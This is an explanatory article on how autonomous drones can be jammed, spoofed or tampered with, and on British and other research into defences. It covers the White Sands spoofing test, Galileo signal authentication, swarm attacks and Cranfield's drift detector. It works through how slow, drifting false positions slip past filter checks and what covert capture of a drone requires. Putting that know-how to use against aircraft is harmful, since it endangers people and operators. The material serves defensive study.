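# Vulnerabilities of autonomous drones and British research on countering them

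## How an autonomous drone works and where it can be attacked

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that chooses some of its actions, such as its route, without an operator commanding each one. Armed forces fly drones for reconnaissance and attack, and civilian users fly them to inspect structures, survey land and deliver medical supplies. Like uncrewed platforms on land and at sea, drones depend on outside signals and on software that turns those signals into movement. An adversary can stop any of these platforms or send it to the wrong place, without touching it, by blocking or falsifying the signals or altering the software.

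Part of this subject belongs to electronic warfare, the military use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. That part is as old as military radio. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Royal Navy explored jamming in 1902 and that a Russian operator first used it in combat during the Russo-Japanese War, transmitting over the signals that corrected Japanese naval gunfire. The newer parts come from computer security and machine learning.

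Take a small drone that has to fly a few kilometres, photograph a railway bridge and come back by itself. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, describe the usual parts of such an aircraft: a flight controller that keeps it stable and on its path, an onboard computer, a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, cameras or lidar, and a radio. Their survey, Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) between them cover these weaknesses:

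| Part | What it takes for granted | How an adversary can abuse this |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Signals of the right form come from satellites | Jamming, spoofing, rebroadcasting |
| Inertial sensors | Readings reflect only the drone's own motion | Physical interference with the sensor |
| Cameras, lidar and recognition software | The scene is what it appears to be | False signals, misleading images |
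| Route planner | Stored routes and no-fly zones are correct | Altering the database |
| Flight controller | Its software is the maker's | Injected code, replaced firmware |
| Radio link | Messages get through and come from the operator | Jamming, eavesdropping, forged commands |
| Ground station and suppliers | Computers and components are clean | Malware, tampering before delivery |

### Finding its position

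The drone gets its position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), of which the American GPS is the best known. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and transmits a coded signal, together with the data from which a receiver can work out where the satellite is. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. With a perfect clock, three distances would be enough to fix its place. A cheap receiver has no such clock, and a timing error of one microsecond puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, beside its three coordinates, and needs a fourth satellite. For each satellite *i*, at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the equation is

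ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Engineers call ρᵢ a pseudorange because it still contains the clock error. Four satellites give four equations for x, y, z and b. In normal use the calculated position is accurate to about 5 to 10 metres, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011), a study of how far Britain relies on these systems.

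The receiver can solve the equations no matter who sent the signals. False signals whose delays are consistent with each other give a false position and time that fit the equations as well as the true ones.

The signals are also very weak. The Academy puts the power reaching a receiver on the ground at perhaps 10⁻¹⁶ watts. That is well below the surrounding radio noise, as the Government Office for Science explained in its review *Satellite-derived Time and Position* (2018), and receivers can pick out the signals only by looking for their characteristic shape. Jamming adds noise so that the receiver loses the signal. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The Academy separately lists rebroadcasting, or "meaconing", in which somebody receives a genuine signal and retransmits it, sometimes by accident, and nearby receivers work out a wrong position from it.

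Military signals carry authentication codes to protect against spoofing. The GPS signals that civilian drones use are unencrypted, and for most of the history of satellite navigation, civilian receivers could not check where a signal came from. That changed in part on 24 July 2025, when a digital signature on Galileo's open signal entered service after a public test phase. No other satellite navigation system then offered such a signature freely to civilian users, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025). The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* reports that a year later manufacturers were building the check into commercial receivers.

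The signature proves that the navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody changed it. But the receiver calculates distance from the signal's time of arrival, and a genuine message that somebody has delayed and rebroadcast still carries a valid signature. A further service to authenticate the ranging signal itself was still in preparation when the centre published *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. The centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* explains that the signature makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

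Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration, and the flight computer uses these measurements to work out how the drone has moved since its last known position. A radio jammer cannot cut off this information, though sound and electromagnetic interference can disturb the sensors. The estimated position drifts over time because the computer adds up acceleration to get speed, then speed to get distance. A small constant error in acceleration therefore produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high puts the position out by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Much more accurate inertial sensors are usually too heavy and expensive for a small drone.

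According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside permitted areas and return home. Britain does not yet have a national alternative for them to fall back on. The government's overview *Positioning, Navigation and Timing* (2025) describes the country as almost completely dependent on satellites for position and time, and lists a ground-based radio system called eLoran among the proposals still to be developed.

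### Combining the measurements

The drone now has two accounts of its movement, one from satellites and one from its inertial sensors, and often others from a barometer or a compass. Sensor fusion combines them into one estimate. The usual method is the Kalman filter, or a version of it, the extended Kalman filter, for motion that does not follow straight-line equations. The filter stores an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation, together with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is, and it repeats three steps many times a second:

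1. Predict. From the last estimate and a model of how the drone moves, it calculates where the drone should be now. The uncertainty grows a little.
2. Measure. It takes a new reading, for instance from the satellite receiver, and finds the difference between the reading and the prediction.
3. Correct. It moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading. The uncertainty shrinks.

How far it moves depends on which of the two is more reliable. For a single quantity, such as distance flown, the rule is

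new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the reading. Suppose the filter predicts that the drone has flown 500 metres towards the bridge, with a typical error of 5 metres, and the satellite receiver gives 510 metres, with the same typical error. Then K is 25/50, or 0.5, and the new estimate is 505 metres. If time without satellite data has raised the prediction's typical error to 10 metres, K becomes 100/125, or 0.8, and the estimate is 508 metres. The longer a drone has gone without satellite data, the more weight the filter gives the next satellite reading, whether it is true or false.

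The filter works very well against the errors it was designed for, which are random and roughly known in size. But it treats a steady, precise, false position supplied by an attacker as a good measurement, so autopilots add a check. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes the check in PX4, a control system common in research and industry. The filter leaves out any reading that differs too much from its prediction, and PX4 treats a long run of such readings as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. This check is less independent than it looks, because earlier satellite readings helped to produce the prediction.

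### Avoiding obstacles and steering

At the bridge, knowing the position to within 10 metres is not enough, because there are cables and branches closer than that. The drone detects them with cameras or with lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software then turns this data into a list of things to avoid. On many drones this software is a neural network, a program that has learned from a large number of examples what a cable or a tree looks like.

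A neural network gives an answer for any image, even one unlike its training data. Small, deliberate changes to an input, often too slight for a person to see, can make that answer wrong. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a drone that manoeuvres to avoid an obstacle that does not exist. Lidar has a different weakness, because it measures distance from returning light on the assumption that the light is its own echo.

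Once the drone knows its position and where the obstacles are, it chooses a path. In a conventional design, a planning program searches for a short route that avoids obstacles and forbidden areas. Much of this planning happens before take-off, on a computer on the ground, and the route depends on the accuracy of the stored data. Shrestha and colleagues point out that an intruder in the database could change flight paths or switch off no-fly zones.

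Some newer designs replace part of this chain with a neural network that converts sensor readings directly into steering commands. Developers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good flying. The network can cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but it leaves engineers fewer places to look for a fault. A conventional planner keeps a list of obstacles that an engineer can later compare with the camera picture, while a learned controller may hold the same information somewhere among many thousands of numbers.

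The flight controller, the last link in the chain, compares the drone's measured orientation with the intended one and adjusts the motors to correct the difference. False data does damage fastest here. A drone with a false position can still fly steadily to the wrong place, but *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey, notes that corrupted orientation estimates destabilise the control loop itself. An unstable drone may fall out of the air. An attacker who replaces the controller's firmware, its built-in software, does not need to falsify sensor data, and Shrestha and colleagues expect such an attacker to gain complete control. They add that tampering in the supply chain may be hard to detect once the drone is on its mission.

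### Reporting to the operator

Throughout the flight, the drone sends its position, its condition and often live video to a ground station, which sends back commands. Jamming this link has a different effect from jamming satellite signals, because the drone can still determine its position but receives no commands. It then hovers, lands or returns to its starting point, depending on how the operator has set the autopilot. Returning normally requires GPS, so an adversary who also jams the satellite signals takes away the most useful of the three responses.

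The standard defence against jamming is to spread the radio signal over a wider range of frequencies. A transmitter can hop rapidly between channels in an order that only it and the receiver know, or combine its message with a code that makes it harder to jam. Sharifi and colleagues rate both techniques as highly suitable for small drones because they add little weight or computing. However, some jammers can follow the hopping pattern. Antenna arrays that cancel out interference from one direction would give better protection, but small drones can seldom carry them. Researchers also test against different jammers and measure different things, and there is no standard benchmark, so it is hard to tell which defence works best.

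An adversary may prefer to use the link rather than block it. Sharifi and colleagues cite a demonstration by Rodday and others, who exploited an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption to get between a drone and its operator and insert their own commands. Good encryption prevents such attacks, but it does not stop jamming or protect against a compromised ground station. Shrestha and colleagues report that a virus infected the systems behind American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. It spread on removable drives and recorded the pilots' keystrokes during missions.

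### Lost data and false data

These attacks either deprive the drone of data or give it false data, and the second kind is usually harder to notice.

When a receiver loses the satellites, it stops producing a position. The software can detect this and switch to a fallback, even if that is only landing. Loss can still be dangerous. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its own control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two, and the South Korean military reportedly investigated whether North Korean GPS interference was to blame. Loss is also not always clear-cut. Weak jamming may only make a position less accurate, and the effect of a jammer that transmits in short bursts, only when it detects traffic on the link, can look like an ordinary bad connection.

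False data arrives in the expected form and at the expected rate, so it may not trigger an alarm. The Government Office for Science used the phrase "hazardously misleading information" for what a receiver may then pass on to the systems that depend on it. Whether anyone notices depends largely on how implausible the data is. In 2017, numerous ships in the Black Sea reported interference after their receivers gave them positions on dry land. Any sailor could see that those positions were wrong, but a crew might not have noticed an error of a few hundred metres in open water.

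A sudden jump in the satellite position produces a large gap between that reading and the navigation filter's prediction, and the filter's checks catch it quickly. A slow drift produces only a tiny gap each time, because every new prediction starts from an estimate that has already absorbed the earlier error. Detectors that look for such gaps raise no alarm until the accumulated error is large enough to affect the flight, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). A detector can do better if it compares the satellite position with a source that the satellite signals have not influenced, such as a camera's view of the ground, provided the adversary has not falsified that source as well.

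Yu and colleagues sort defences into prevention, detection and mitigation. Jamming is usually easy to detect, and engineers focus on mitigation, which means finding a way for the drone to keep operating without the signal. A spoofing attack has to be detected before mitigation can begin.

### Flying without a link

Jamming the radio link cannot stop a drone that does not depend on it. This is a strong reason to move decisions from the operator to the aircraft, and the heavy use of jamming in Ukraine has made it stronger. But if nobody is watching the drone, nobody may notice when an adversary deceives its sensors. In a review, the Government Office for Science similarly judged that systems that get the time from satellites are at greater risk because most are automatic and many are unattended.

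How much a human observer helps depends on what the radio link carries. The marker on the operator's map comes from the drone's own position estimate, so it is wrong whenever the estimate is wrong. The position that American rules require drones to broadcast to others nearby would normally be wrong in the same way. Video is more useful, since a pilot who sees a river where the map shows a railway has independent evidence that something is wrong. But video needs far more radio capacity than coordinates do, and jamming cuts it off first. The drone could instead fly by itself and report only occasionally, but a missing report might then mean jamming, a crash or a hill blocking the signal.

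Making a drone more autonomous therefore replaces one vulnerability with another, and the benefit depends on how well the drone can check its own sensors.

### Who does the research in Britain

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, lists "verification, validation and vulnerabilities" as one of its key capability areas in its guidance page *Robotics and autonomous systems*, last updated in 2022. This work involves designing and testing systems "to ensure they are behaving as intended and not open ...". The ministry's science and technology portfolio of January 2023 set a similar goal for its autonomy programme, which was to develop hardened systems that are "resilient against adversarial attack and technological errors". Both documents state aims but don't give test results or identify which weaknesses Dstl has found in British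 drones.

Since 2025 Dstl has belonged to the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the Ministry of Defence that develops and buys equipment. That year's Strategic Defence Review proposed a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, which might keep the Dstl name. In September 2025 the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry had not yet decided what form the organisation would take, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

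For years, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) ran open competitions for companies and universities. UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation* announced in July 2025 that the new organisation would unite DASA with several other innovation units, and the government's register entry for the *Defence and Security Accelerator* records its closure on 2 February 2026. UK Defence Innovation now runs the competitions, some of them jointly with Dstl, though older projects still carry DASA's name.

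The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and industry, launched in 2024. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and the innovation company Plexal as partners. The research areas in *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* are the AI supply chain, AI agents and AI infrastructure. Drones are not among them, but supply chain research is still relevant to drones because a developer who builds on someone else's pre-trained network inherits any fault or tampering in it.

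Universities outside the partnership work on drones more directly. Cranfield University has studied aircraft that receive false position data, and researchers at City, University of London (City St George's since a merger in 2024) have worked with Dstl on attacks on a machine-learning system that pilots a drone.

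## GPS spoofing: the 2012 White Sands experiment

On 19 June 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and a group of students sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone and made it dive towards the New Mexico desert. Engineers already knew that civilian receivers accept false signals. A US Department of Transportation study had warned of the danger in 2001, and a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory published a simple demonstration in 2002. But nobody had shown in public that a flying drone, with its other sensors and its own checks, would follow the false signals. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the test the first known unequivocal demonstration.

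### The test

The Department of Homeland Security was preparing outdoor tests at White Sands Missile Range, where universities could try out protections for civilian GPS. It agreed to include an attack on a drone if the Texas group supplied the people, equipment and drone, as Humphreys told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives a month after the test.

The group chose the Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter about 1.5 metres long, of a type that police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) notes that the group flew it exactly as sold. Its extended Kalman filter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, and Humphreys considered the design representative of much larger commercial drones. The receiver also had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others. This check works against a faulty satellite,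 but at White Sands it had nothing to discard because the false signals were all consistent with each other.

After a rehearsal in the university's football stadium, the group placed its transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres from the drone. The drone's operator commanded it to hover at 50 feet (15 metres) according to the testimony, or at about 60 feet (18 metres) according to Shepard and colleagues. The group then sent signals indicating that the drone was drifting upwards, and the autopilot responded by diving. At about 10 feet, a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash. The operator had been in radio contact throughout, and nothing on the display had looked wrong.

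The Hornet Mini dived because its filter used the vertical speed from GPS, even though the drone took its height from the altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. In the prediction step, a false upward speed raised the filter's estimate of the drone's height. The altimeter reading only partly corrected this, so the estimate stayed too high and the flight controller made the drone descend to compensate.

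### Capturing a drone and controlling it

A hovering drone stays in place by comparing its estimated position with the intended one and flying to close the gap. If false signals shift the estimate 5 metres east, the autopilot flies 5 metres west. The estimate then matches the intended position, but the drone is 5 metres west of it.

Kerns and others, from the same group, worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its position and velocity estimates. They also distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, in which the spoofer tries to avoid detection.

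Capturing a drone covertly is much harder than disrupting its navigation. The false signals have to match the genuine ones at the drone's antenna before they diverge, since otherwise the drone's calculated position may jump and even a simple check could detect the spoofing. The spoofer therefore needs to know the drone's position in flight to within a few metres and its velocity to within a few metres per second. Humphreys called this a substantial challenge because it implies accurate tracking by radar or lidar. Someone who only wants to disrupt the drone's navigation, and does not mind being noticed, does not need this information.

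Control after capture is harder still. Spoofing breaks the feedback loop that keeps the drone steady, because the GPS position no longer depends on where the drone is. To steer the drone with any precision, the spoofer has to track its true movement, anticipate how its controller will react and estimate its intended path. Across the campus rehearsal and the White Sands test, the group achieved short-term control in all three dimensions, but it did not fly the drone to a chosen place and land it there. Humphreys compared a captured drone to a wild stallion: "You can jump on its back; can you ride it?" Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control is certainly difficult, although making a drone crash is not.

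### Iran's claim to have captured an RQ-170

Six months before the test, Iran had claimed to have carried out a more difficult spoofing attack. In December 2011 it captured an RQ-170, a surveillance drone operated by the CIA, and showed it on television with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it start an automatic return to its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, Iran then sent the drone false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead.

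Shepard and colleagues call these claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are very difficult to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals and faked civilian ones, if the drone's software switched to civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals. It is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback.

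Humphreys told the U.S. House of Representatives to take Iran's word "with a couple of doses of salt", but he worried that the claim might have some merit because the aircraft had arrived intact. Its condition suggests a fairly gentle landing but does not show what caused it, and a technical fault is another possibility. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the question. The White Sands test makes one step of the Iranian story more believable, since a drone that relies on civilian GPS will follow false signals. But the Texas group was targeting its own drone, which hovered in plain view and had a navigation system the group knew.

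### Checking how strong the signal is and where it comes from

In his testimony, Humphreys also reviewed the available defences. The cheapest was to measure the total power arriving in the GPS band, because false signals add to it. At least one mass-market receiver already did this crudely, and it would readily have detected the White Sands attack. But the power also varies naturally, so the alarm cannot be too sensitive, and false signals only slightly stronger than the genuine ones would usually go undetected.

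The check is still useful in combination with another. A spoofer who has to transmit at low power cannot drown out the genuine signals, which then leave a visible distortion in the receiver's measurements. Software can look for this distortion without new hardware. But reflections from buildings and the ground produce a similar distortion, and they change constantly as a drone moves, so the method suits fixed receivers better.

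The direction of a signal is harder to fake, because genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all of its false signals from one place. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect this from small differences in the arriving waves. Humphreys rated the method extremely effective, provided that nobody can tamper with the antennas, but the extra antennas add cost and weight. Researchers from Cornell University tested a single-antenna version against the Texas group's signals at White Sands. It detected every attack they tried it on within a second, with no false alarms. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small, and Humphreys expected such a receiver to cost several times as much as an ordinary one.

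A receiver can also compare GPS with other satellite systems, such as Galileo or Russia's GLONASS. The spoofer then has to imitate them all, though the work grows only in proportion to the number of systems. The receiver needs software to make the comparison, which the multi-system receivers on sale in 2012 did not have.

### Authenticated signals

Humphreys wanted the United States to add a digital signature to civilian GPS, and compared it to the watermark in a banknote, which anyone can check and anyone can ignore. In the best case, Humphreys thought, it would take five years. Thirteen years later the idea was still a recommendation: RNTF's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) reports that an official advisory board had proposed a comparable service for GPS. (RNTF, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, is an American group that campaigns for alternatives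 to GPS.)

Europe's Galileo was the first satellite navigation system to add a digital signature to its civilian navigation data, in 2025. Many receivers need only new software to read it, according to the European Space Agency. The European GNSS Service Centre says a planned extension will also cover navigation data from GPS satellites.

Drones face another difficulty besides the rebroadcasting problem. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it. Under those terms, a drone flying over a crowd could not rely on the signature alone.

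The other difficulty is jamming. Islam, Hammarberg and colleagues at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals during a real jamming episode in eastern Estonia, and RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reproduces their findings. The receiver never lost the signals completely, but authentication failed for some satellites and became less available overall, although nobody was spoofing. A jammer can therefore easily deprive a drone of its position if the drone rejects all unauthenticated data, but a drone that falls back on such data is open to the same sequence of jamming and spoofing that experts suggested for the RQ-170.

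Galileo's second service, the Signal Authentication Service, protects the ranging signal itself. The satellites transmit an encrypted code that a spoofer cannot generate in advance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre, a server will publish pieces of the code over the internet, locked with keys that the satellites broadcast later, so that receivers do not have to store secret keys. Once a key arrives, the receiver can unlock a piece of the code and look for it in the signal it received earlier.

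On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it for the first time. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities deliberately broadcast interference. The service must be validated before it can enter operation, and validation is due in 2027, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). ESA expects the two Galileo services together to defeat a wide range of spoofing attacks, but some limits will remain. A delayed rebroadcast would still contain the genuine code. Any scheme that releases its keys afterwards also confirms a position only after a wait, but aviation requires a warning within two seconds, as Humphreys pointed out in 2012.

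### Comparing GPS with the drone's own prediction

Another defence is the navigation filter's own check for readings too far from its prediction. The usual test calculates

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

and flags the reading when d² exceeds a threshold. Here ν is the measured position minus the predicted one, and S is the covariance of that difference, which describes how large it normally is in each direction. In one dimension S is just P + R, the prediction's variance plus the reading's, and d² is the squared gap divided by that sum. The same gap therefore scores higher when the filter's estimate is precise than when it is uncertain.

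For two horizontal axes with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres, d² = (νₓ² + νᵧ²)/9. With a threshold of 9.21, random error alone sets off the alarm for one genuine reading in a hundred. If a false signal suddenly moves the position by 15 metres, the score is 225/9, or 25, which sets off the alarm. A step of 0.5 metres scores 0.25/9, or about 0.03, and passes, as does any single step of less than about 9.1 metres.

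Now suppose that the drone is hovering and that every reading places it another 0.5 metres to the east. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore random errors and let the filter move its estimate halfway towards each reading (K = 0.5):

| Reading | False position, metres east | Gap from prediction, metres | d² | New estimate, metres east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
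| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 49.50 |

The gap never exceeds 1 metre, because the estimate keeps following the false readings. After a hundred readings the estimate is almost 50 metres wrong, and no reading has come near the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.11 would not help, since about 95% of genuine readings would then fail the test.

Averaging the gap over many readings works better, because random errors largely cancel out and a steady push does not. In this example, the average would reveal the attack after about 85 readings, when the estimate was already more than 40 metres out. A slower push would take longer to detect.

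The comparison's reliability also depends on the quality of the inertial sensors used for the prediction. Humphreys estimated that a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared might go unnoticed in a small drone, compared with 0.1 in a larger aircraft with better sensors. Over ten seconds, starting from rest, these would produce false displacements of 25 metres and 5 metres. Better sensors help only if the software checks for suspicious accelerations. Many systems also use GPS to correct the slow drift of their inertial sensors, so a spoofer who alters the signal slowly can corrupt the inertial data meant to expose the attack. Sharifi and colleagues still list spoofing detection that combines satellite and inertial data on low-cost autopilots as a task for future research. Cranfield University has looked for slow drift in a learned controller's estimates of how well its flight will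 go, and British trials have tested navigation without satellites.

Humphreys did not expect any defence to be perfect and proposed a modest rule. Non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) would have to withstand or detect each of four standard laboratory attacks. The Hornet Mini, which weighed between 10 and 13 pounds, would have been exempt. Detection is only useful if the drone can then do something safe without GPS, and Shepard and colleagues recommended that drones have both capabilities.

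### Spoofing in swarms

Drones in a swarm steer by each other's reported positions, so an error too small to endanger a single drone can be dangerous in a swarm. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) studied what happens when an attacker deceives only one member of a swarm in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*.

Each drone in such a swarm repeatedly balances three aims: to reach the destination, to avoid collisions and to stay with the group. In one example, five drones approach an obstacle, and the fifth is about to pass it on the right. False signals make the fourth drone move away from its neighbour. The fifth drone turns to close the gap and crashes, because the pull towards the group outweighs its avoidance of the obstacle. The drone that received the false signals is undamaged, which makes the cause harder to trace.

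The researchers tested two published control methods in a simulator. The Vicsek algorithm, which gives priority to formation, had to guide a swarm past one obstacle to a destination 233.5 metres away. The Olfati-Saber algorithm, which gives priority to avoiding obstacles, had to explore an area 300 metres square with 14 obstacles. They ran 100 missions for each combination of algorithm, swarm size and false offset. No drone collided in any mission without an attack. A search program then varied which drone received false positions, in which direction and for how long, and looked for a case in which a different drone crashed or stopped making progress. It found one in the following percentages of missions:

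| Swarm size | Vicsek, 5 m offset | Vicsek, 10 m offset | Olfati-Saber, 5 m offset | Olfati-Saber, 10 m offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 drones | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 drones | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

The averages were 60.2% for Vicsek and 86.5% for Olfati-Saber. Larger swarms did worse because they were denser, which left less room for error. Prioritizing obstacle avoidance did not protect Olfati-Saber, because drones that stopped or swerved for an obstacle got in each other's way.

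These figures do not measure a real attack's chance of success. The program could replay the same mission until it found a harmful combination, whereas a real attacker would normally get one attempt. The study also assumed that the attacker knew the control method, the route and the position of the obstacle, and could deceive one drone without affecting the rest. There was no wind, real radio signal or camera, and both algorithms used only GPS positions to avoid collisions. A swarm whose members could see each other would probably do better.

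Even so, the study found a gap in existing defences. Yao and colleagues note that most spoofing detectors for single drones ignore offsets below 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. With the 3-metre standard deviation used above, a 5-metre offset scores only 2.8. Averaging over many readings may be too slow, since the harmful deception lasted about eight seconds on average with the Vicsek algorithm and little more than one with Olfati-Saber. Checking whether a drone reports different positions to different neighbours does not help either, because the deceived drone reports the same wrong position to all of them. The researchers recommend faster and more precise detection, for example by checking GPS against other onboard sensors. They also ask developers to allow for false positions when balancing the need to keep formation against the need to avoid collisions.

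## Cranfield University's research on drones fed false positions

A spoofer who shifts a drone's reported position slowly enough can get past the check that compares each satellite reading with the navigation filter's prediction. Deepak Kumar Panda and Weisi Guo of Cranfield University looked for signs of such an attack in the software that decides where the drone flies. Reinforcement learning often trains two neural networks, one to steer the drone and another to forecast how well the rest of the flight will go. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), Panda and Guo tested whether a change in the forecast reveals the attack.

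The UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowship programme funded the study, with backing from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the office of the government's chief science adviser on national security. The paper discusses civilian drones, such as those that deliver parcels or monitor crops. The group has also tried to train drones to fly well even when fed false positions.

### Forecasting how the flight will go

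The simulated drone had to reach a goal and avoid a moving obstacle. It calculated its own position from simulated satellite signals and received the obstacle's position through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast where they are. Panda and Guo trained it with a method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses two networks. The policy network chooses an action, and the critic estimates the value of taking that action in the current situation:

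Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r₀ is the immediate reward, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. In this study γ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for about 37% of an immediate one.

At each step, the drone received a penalty proportional to its distance from the goal. It received further penalties for flying too close to the obstacle or hitting it, and a bonus of 3 for reaching the goal. In a normal flight, the critic's estimate therefore rose gradually towards zero as the drone approached its destination.

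The attack began after 100 seconds. In 50 equal steps, it shifted the drone's reported position from the true one to a fixed false one. From then on, the drone appeared to make no progress, however it flew. The critic's estimate stayed low, and the flight ended in an emergency landing.

### Detecting the change

Panda and Guo used Bayesian online change-point detection, a method that Adams and MacKay published in 2007, to decide when the estimates had changed. The method assumes that a series of values consists of separate stretches, each with its own typical level. The run length, l, is the number of steps since the latest stretch began. The detector keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all whenever a new value arrives.

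The revision needs a hazard rate, H, which is the probability of a change at any given step before the new value is known. A hazard rate of 0.01 means one change in every hundred steps on average. It also needs a measure of how well each run length predicts the new value, q. For this, the detector uses the Gaussian or "bell curve" likelihood:

p(q | l) = exp(−(q − μₗ)² / 2s²) / √(2πs²)

μₗ is the average of the values in that run. The variance s² combines the normal scatter of the values with the uncertainty about their average. Flights without an attack supply the starting average and scatter. The update then has two parts:

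new P(l + 1) ∝ old P(l) × (1 − H) × p(q | l)

new P(0) ∝ H × Σₗ old P(l) × p(q | l)

In the first line, the run continues and grows by one step. In the second, a change has just happened and the count returns to zero. The detector divides all the results by their total so that they add up to 1, and recalculates the averages. It raises the alarm if the most probable run length is no greater than a chosen threshold. (Every run is short at the start of a flight, so the rule makes sense only after the first few steps.)

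An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the critic's estimate has been steady at −10 for 21 steps, so that the detector is practically certain of a run length of 20. It then falls to −13 and stays there. Let H be 0.01, let s be 1 for every run, and set the alarm threshold at 3:

| New value | Probability that the old run continues | Probability that a new run began at the first −13 | Most probable run length |
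|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | 99% | 1% | 21 |
| −13 | 61% | 38% | 22 |
| −13 | 4% | 93% | 2 (alarm) |

The remaining few per cent belong to runs that began later. The first low value has no effect on the probabilities, because both parts of the update contain the same likelihood, which cancels out. The detector needs further values to tell a change from a freak reading. If the estimate had gone straight back to −10, the probability of a new run would have dropped to about 0.01%.

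A gradual fall is harder to detect. If the estimate in this example dropped by 0.5 at each step, the old run would remain the most probable until the sixth low value. The most probable run would then be one that began several steps earlier, so the most probable run length would fall only to 4, which is still above the threshold. Raising the threshold would detect this fall but also make some false alarms more likely.

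The choice of hazard rate and threshold therefore matters a great deal, but Panda and Guo state neither value. Normal flights also pose a problem because the method assumes a constant level within each run, whereas the critic's estimate rises as the drone nears its goal. The assumed scatter has to be wide enough to allow for this rise, but not so wide that it hides an attack.

### How well the detector worked

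Panda and Guo trained the drone for 200 simulated flights of up to 500 steps each, the first 30 of them largely random exploration. They then compared their detector with three others over 20 test flights:

- An LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences and flags those that it reproduces badly, gave too many false alarms.
- The Page-Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from a running average until the total crosses a limit, often missed the attack.
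- A conventional detector that applies thresholds to properties of the satellite signal also missed many attacks.

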